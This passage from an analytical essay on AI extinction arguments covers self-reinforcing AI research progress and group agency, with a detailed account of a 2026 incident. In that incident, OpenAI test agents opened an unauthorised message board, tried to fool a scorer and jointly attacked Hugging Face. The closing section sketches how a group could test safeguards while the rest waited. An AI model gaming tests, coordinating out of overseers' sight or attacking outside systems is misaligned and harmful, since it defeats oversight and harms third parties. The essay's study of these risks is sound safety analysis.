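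At the threshold, each point a model gains leads to about one more. A model that scores one point higher raises research productivity by 15%, which eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. That improvement adds 6.5 × 0.15, or roughly one point, to the score. If each point raised productivity by only 9%, the first point would lead to about 0.6 of another, then to about a third of a point, and the effect would fade after adding less than two points in all.

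Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them four times as productive. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

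The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely to be too high. METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI systems, also has doubts about such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns an earlier Anthropic report, cites research showing that well-calibrated answers to similar questions are hard to get. Engineers' productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research requires computing power as well as labour.

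Other uncertainties could raise the estimate. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If productivity rose by only 50% over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six, the recent figure would be about 18% per point, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so even 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining but that the loop is getting stronger. The claim that progress is not yet self-sustaining is a best guess, and a few better measurements could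 overturn it.

#### What the companies report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a measure of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

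These figures are self-reported too. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The figures also measure who does the work, but the argument about self-reinforcement depends on how much faster the work goes. If Claude did a quarter of the tasks but people still had to finish the slowest ones, progress might hardly speed up.

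Suppose a research project consists of 50 hours of programming and 50 hours of deciding what to try next. If AI makes the programming a hundred times faster, the project takes 50.5 hours instead of 100. Even instant programming would only halve the time, because deciding what to try next would still take 50 hours. The Decoder reports that human code review is now such a bottleneck at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks like these to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot help with becomes the main constraint.

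AI has improved very quickly on tests such as CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic accepts, however, that public tests cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

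The Decoder also reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign of progress flattening. This is weak evidence, since growth with a ceiling looks almost exactly like growth without one early on. Goertzel mentions the futurist Ray Kurzweil's view that long exponential trends consist of many S-shaped curves, with a new technology taking over as the old one levels off. If so, continued growth depends on whether AI systems can find the next technology, which we can't tell from smooth progress so far.

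#### An outside assessment

In November METR published the most independent evidence so far. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data and let them interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that they found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default.

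Other researchers cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the wider problem that public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

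Even if the company's pace has doubled, this doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year up to 2025, and that the world's supply of AI chips more than triples each year. A company with far more people and chips should go faster even if its models contribute nothing to research.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the doubling in its summary, and many people will remember only that figure. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) explains why speed alone is a poor guide to whether progress is self-reinforcing. He divides the boost that an improvement in AI gives to later research by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The result is similar to the number epidemiologists use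 for the spread of a disease. Above 1, small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they shrink. In his simplest model, extra money and researchers speed up progress without changing this number, so progress can be fast while the number is below 1. The number can also rise above 1 some time before anyone notices an acceleration. If the remaining discoveries become hard enough, it falls below 1 again and the acceleration ends.

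### Speed, stopping and direction

Self-reinforcement matters to the extinction argument because it speeds up AI progress, and safeguards take time. If testers need six months to find out whether a model is safe, and AI capabilities double every year, the newest models will be about 1.4 times as capable as the tested one when the results arrive, or four times as capable if capabilities double every three months.

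People's attention is already scarce. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at a time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. One of the company's monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. If the agents' work doubled every few months and the number of reviewers did not, people would see a shrinking share of it.

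Self-reinforcement can also make a process harder to stop, especially when it extends across many organisations. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can amplify one another's gains even if no laboratory's gains would grow in isolation. In an invented example, ten laboratories each have a number of 0.7 for their own research, and the discoveries of the other nine together add 0.4. The total is 1.1, which is above 1, so gains grow. If one laboratory closes, the total for each of the others falls only to about 1.06, so gains still grow. This can happen without any laboratory wanting it. But if all ten stopped sharing their discoveries, each would fall back to 0.7 and the gains would die away.

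Delays are a weaker remedy because, in Burtsev's model, a longer wait between generations of AI slows the amplification but cannot by itself stop it. If a generation takes six months, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build the next one lengthens the cycle by at most about 8%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lengthen it by a third to a half. That could give testers and governments valuable time, and might give the social brakes that Jedlička describes a chance to work.

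However, self-reinforcement does not give a system a goal. The formula for proportional growth is the same whether *x* counts weapons or vaccines. An AI that became a thousand times better at research could apply that ability to whatever research someone gave it, or to whatever aims it had developed. Anyone who predicts extinction from such growth still has to explain why the aims of the system, or of the people who control it, would lead to extinction.

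One could object that growth is never quite neutral, because anything that grows for long enough uses more land, energy and material. A process whose energy use grew by 3% a year would use about 19 times as much after a century and about 370 times as much after two. Such a process could ruin the conditions people need without having any aim.

Whether the process causes human extinction depends on which limit it reaches first. If it runs short of chips, customers or usable discoveries while there is still plenty of farmland, it stalls and people survive. A growing process without a goal has no reason to look for a way around the limit, though the companies and people inside it may. An agent that needed the growth would start looking before it reached the limit.

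## Whether a group of AI agents can act as one agent

A large group of AI agents is harder to classify than a growing industry. If people try to stop the group, its members might each try to get around the attempt separately, so people can deal with them one at a time. Or the group might act as a unit and carry on when people stop any one member. Philosophers worked out conditions for group agency by thinking about companies, courts and states. An evaluation that went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026 provided a case in which all the members were machines.

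### Conditions for a group agent

The best-known conditions come from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose book *Group Agency* appeared in 2011. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates them as three requirements for any agent, whether a person, a machine or a group:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
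- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, guided by those beliefs.

An airline seems to meet all three. Its booking records represent how full its flights are, its board has set a profit target, and it can add a flight on a busy route. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not qualify, because treating them as one agent explains nothing. List also excludes many groups that cooperate. Workers on strike may share an intention and produce a joint result, but the agents are still the individual workers. The members of a group agent can disagree bitterly about its direction, as long as explaining what the group does still requires treating it as an agent.

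Saying that Microsoft intends to increase its profits might be shorthand for saying that its managers do. List replies that economists and political scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents. A sceptic could accept this as a convenient way to model firms and still deny that a firm has any view beyond those of its managers. The discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting, is a problem for that sceptic.

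### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the three directors of a mining company agree that they should open a new mine if there is enough ore and the price will hold, and not otherwise. They vote by majority on each question.

| Director | Is there enough ore? | Will the price hold? | Should we open the mine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
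| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict the rule that all three accept. The contradiction arises in only six of the 64 ways three people can answer the first two questions, so a company might not notice the problem for years. When it does arise, the company has to find a way to settle it.

The directors could vote only on the ore and the price, and use the results to decide whether to open the mine. The company would then open it, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Or they could vote only on the mine and leave it closed, but the company could then justify its decision only by rejecting something most directors believe about the ore or the price. To have a consistent view on all three questions, the company must depart from the majority on at least one of them.

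A group can even make a decision that every member opposes. If the mine also needs a permit, and each director doubts a different one of the three conditions, every condition still gets two votes out of three. A company that voted on the conditions would then open a mine that all its directors oppose. List cites formal results that generalise this point. A group's view on an issue cannot always depend only on what its members think about that issue, although their views as a whole may still determine it.

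The dilemma shows that a group's view can differ from what most of its members think. It does not prove that the company is an agent, since a spreadsheet that counted the votes and applied the rule would produce the same result. Directors can also manipulate the procedure. If Ben falsely says there is too little ore, that condition gets only one vote and the mine stays closed, as he wants.

Organisations that sign contracts and answer to courts have to resolve such conflicts, because others will hold them to their earlier statements. They need procedures for settling on one position and getting staff to act on it, and these procedures make them candidates for agency. The corporations that Kuipers describes fit this account well.

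Most markets have no such procedures. Share prices might suggest both that oil is about to become expensive and that airlines, which burn a lot of it, will thrive. Nobody has the job of resolving this conflict. A trader who notices it may bet on it and help make the prices consistent, but does so for personal profit. Because prices carry information, a market may have something like beliefs, but it has nothing that ranks outcomes for the market as a whole.

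### Companies as a kind of AI

List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, in which people and their procedures take the place of electronics. But a company cannot act unless some of its members do, whereas an AI system may need little or no human participation once it is running. An organisation made of AI agents would be structured like a company but would lack its dependence on people, which, according to Kulveit and colleagues, helps keep institutions serving human interests.

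List is mainly interested in responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Theorists of group agency would hold the company itself responsible, for instance by fining it. For autonomous AI in high-stakes settings, List wants regulators to require either that the system can act as a moral agent or that someone else accepts liability for it. Neither requirement would be easy to apply to a group of AI agents that nobody set up.

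### What happened in July 2026

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. Each agent had its own target program and a particular flaw to exploit, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed much of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. Their account of what the agents believed and wanted comes largely from the reasoning the agents wrote in those transcripts.

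Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that the assigned flaw is useless against 30% to 40% of the targets. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that agents could leave messages for one another on an internal system, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this unauthorised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

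The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on a test. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they thought an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. So they began looking for a way to fool the scorer that would work for all of them. On 9 July the agent that had started the board suggested that a restricted dataset on Hugging Face might be useful. Another agent took up the search and, early on 11 July, gained access to data on the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join, and the share of the board's active agents taking part rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%.

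The goal of attacking Hugging Face therefore came from an AI agent, as Levine says, but the underlying goal of passing the test came from the task OpenAI had set.

#### Motives and roles

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers. They had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned gaining information about the scorer or access to it, 89 hoped for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something worth sharing.

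The agents quickly took on different roles. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that came from it. Other agents coordinated the attack and divided it into specialised parts. The agents also developed rules for claiming ownership of shared resources, asking others to wait and vetoing plans.

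OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) agrees that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and acted against the goals of their tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on the company's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but the test ran with reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the technical report, the company traced the behaviour back more than two months and considered it as much a failure of alignment as of security.

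Wijk and colleagues warn that their evidence may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They say it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

### Applying the conditions

The agents on the board did have a common aim, and some put it before their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that could help the others learn about the scorer but might ruin their own chances. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, and others persuaded it to go ahead. These sacrifices were smaller than they seem, which makes them weaker evidence that the group's goal overrode a member's. The hesitant agent had decided its own prospects were already close to nil, and many other volunteers had almost used up their budgets.

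The board also gave the agents a shared, if imperfect, picture of their situation. When their software environments began to restart unexpectedly, an early explanation was that the environments were running out of memory. That idea lost support after other agents reported restarts without a memory shortage. A company's staff might revise a mistaken belief similarly.

However, the agents' most important shared belief, that a scorer would read their transcripts, was false. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had no such scorer, so the agents could have got perfect marks by submitting the answers they already had. This mistake doesn't rule out a group agent, since a company can also misjudge its customers. But the agents had taken the idea from a published paper about the test, and many agents reading the same paper could make the same mistake without forming a view as a group.

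Several episodes provide evidence about whether the group persisted when members dropped out. In one, an agent responsible for a shared file went silent after the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, received no objection and replaced the file. The original owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In a similar episode, the founder handed over to its better-funded successor.

The attack itself did not survive a larger loss of agents. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Because many ordinary members stopped along with the coordinators, we cannot tell which loss weakened the attack more.

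### One agent or many copies

One can reasonably argue that the group was an agent. It had a goal, a memory outside any single member, a division of labour and some ability to replace members. Wijk and colleagues think it reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. On 11 July, the attack was a better predictor of what a newcomer to the board would do than the newcomer's own task was.

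The group's rules sometimes changed what a member did, too. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the plan because it saw the email as a form of manipulation, so the first agent did not send it.

On the other reading, these were similar agents reacting alike and copying one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks, and an OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases. Some joined projects with little deliberation. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

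*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with individuals who intentionally synchronise what they do. The second description may fit much of the board's activity. Agents can synchronise without any group decision. Levine gives an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose a program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. Two copies will always cooperate, even though each decides alone.

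The group's procedures were also unreliable. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Another found that someone had changed its work despite a request to leave it alone.

The discursive dilemma is a reason to look for cases where the board resolved conflicting views into a position that differed from what its members separately favoured. In the closest case, the vetoed email, one agent stopped another, and no wider procedure weighed the members' views. The evidence better fits a loose network in which some teams met the conditions for a few hours or days than a single agent with 1,200 parts.

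The two readings imply different remedies. Stopping the coordinators might be enough if coordination made the group dangerous, but if similar agents would behave this way whenever they met, new agents would start again. An earlier episode supports the second possibility. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the internal system, which erased an earlier message board. Within two days the new agents were communicating again, and the founder of the main board did not know that others had already begun. Better training and closer monitoring would therefore be necessary even if the group had been a single agent.

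### Measuring whether a group is a unit

These readings are easier to test in a small experiment. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, put language-model agents into groups of ten and gave each group a hidden target. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to the target. The agents could not communicate, did not know the group's size, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

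Agents that all do the same thing can easily get stuck. Suppose the target is 253 and there are ten agents. If they all choose 25, the total is 250, which is too low, and if they all choose 26, it is 260, which is too high. Identical agents could alternate between the two forever. The group succeeds only if its members choose differently, for example if three choose 26 and seven choose 25.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

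To see whether a group was more than a collection, Riedl measured how well the agents' guesses predicted what happened next. For two agents *X*₁ and *X*₂ and an outcome *Y*, the information they jointly carry about the outcome has four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is whether they match, one coin alone gives no information about the outcome, but both together determine it, so all the information is synergistic. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Clones or perfectly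 synchronised agents provide only redundant information, so measuring synergy could help to distinguish coordination from copying.

Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, but they were faint in any single group. On one test, only about 3.5% of the groups had results that were significant at the usual 5% level, fewer than one would expect by chance. The result became highly significant only when Riedl combined all the groups.

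Instructing agents to think about others had a clearer effect. In those groups, the combined guesses of three agents helped predict the group's next error, while in the other two conditions they did not. But three agents predicted it hardly better than the best pair. Riedl's explanation is that the agents had settled on a shared approach, which made the group stable but much of its information redundant. This alignment is largely why these groups behaved more like a unit than the others.

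They were not significantly more successful, either. Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need members who share a goal and make different contributions.

Adding agents made the task harder, so a developer cannot assume that a larger group will act more like one agent. In 7,150 preliminary trials with groups of three to fifteen, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of fifteen had roughly 37% of the odds of a group of three. When Riedl tried other models, agents using a small Llama model mostly kept oscillating, and agents using Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about how to coordinate.

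These results come from one artificial task, and synergy is not the same as agency. Two coins together give synergistic information about whether they match, because neither coin is enough alone, but they have no goals. Riedl also notes that synergy appears in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated thought. Researchers could still apply the measure to the Hugging Face messages. Hundreds of agents trying the same thing should show mostly redundancy, while the specialised teams might show synergy.

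Riedl and Rosas describe a trade-off between redundancy and synergy. A group with redundant members is robust, because others can supply what a lost member knew. Synergy lets a group do more with the same number of members, but losing even one member can destroy that synergy. A group of AI agents that achieved things none of its members could do alone might therefore be easier to disrupt, unless it had spare members for every role.

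### How far this is from an extinction-level system

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and none of their goals required harming people. They depended on OpenAI for computing power, and most of the active ones stopped when their runs ended. They often tried to get past automated security checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

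A group that threatened human extinction would need a goal that outlasted its members' tasks, and computing power and energy that people could not cut off. It would also need to replace the members it lost and act on the physical world without human help. Of these, the July agents had at most the beginnings of a lasting goal, in the projects they passed on to one another.

The incident is more worrying as evidence of how quickly a narrow task can grow. In less than three days, the agents went from asking for help with a test to attacking another company. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, but none in which an agent tried. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Agents with long-running jobs in a company or government might receive some of the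 missing resources, such as money and a steady supply of computing power, as part of the job.

Even a loose group could also weaken safeguards. Agents that work separately learn nothing when another agent fails a safety check. The July agents shared what they learned, and some risked their own results so that others could find out how the scorer worked. A more capable group could have a few members test a real safeguard this way while the rest behaved well and waited.
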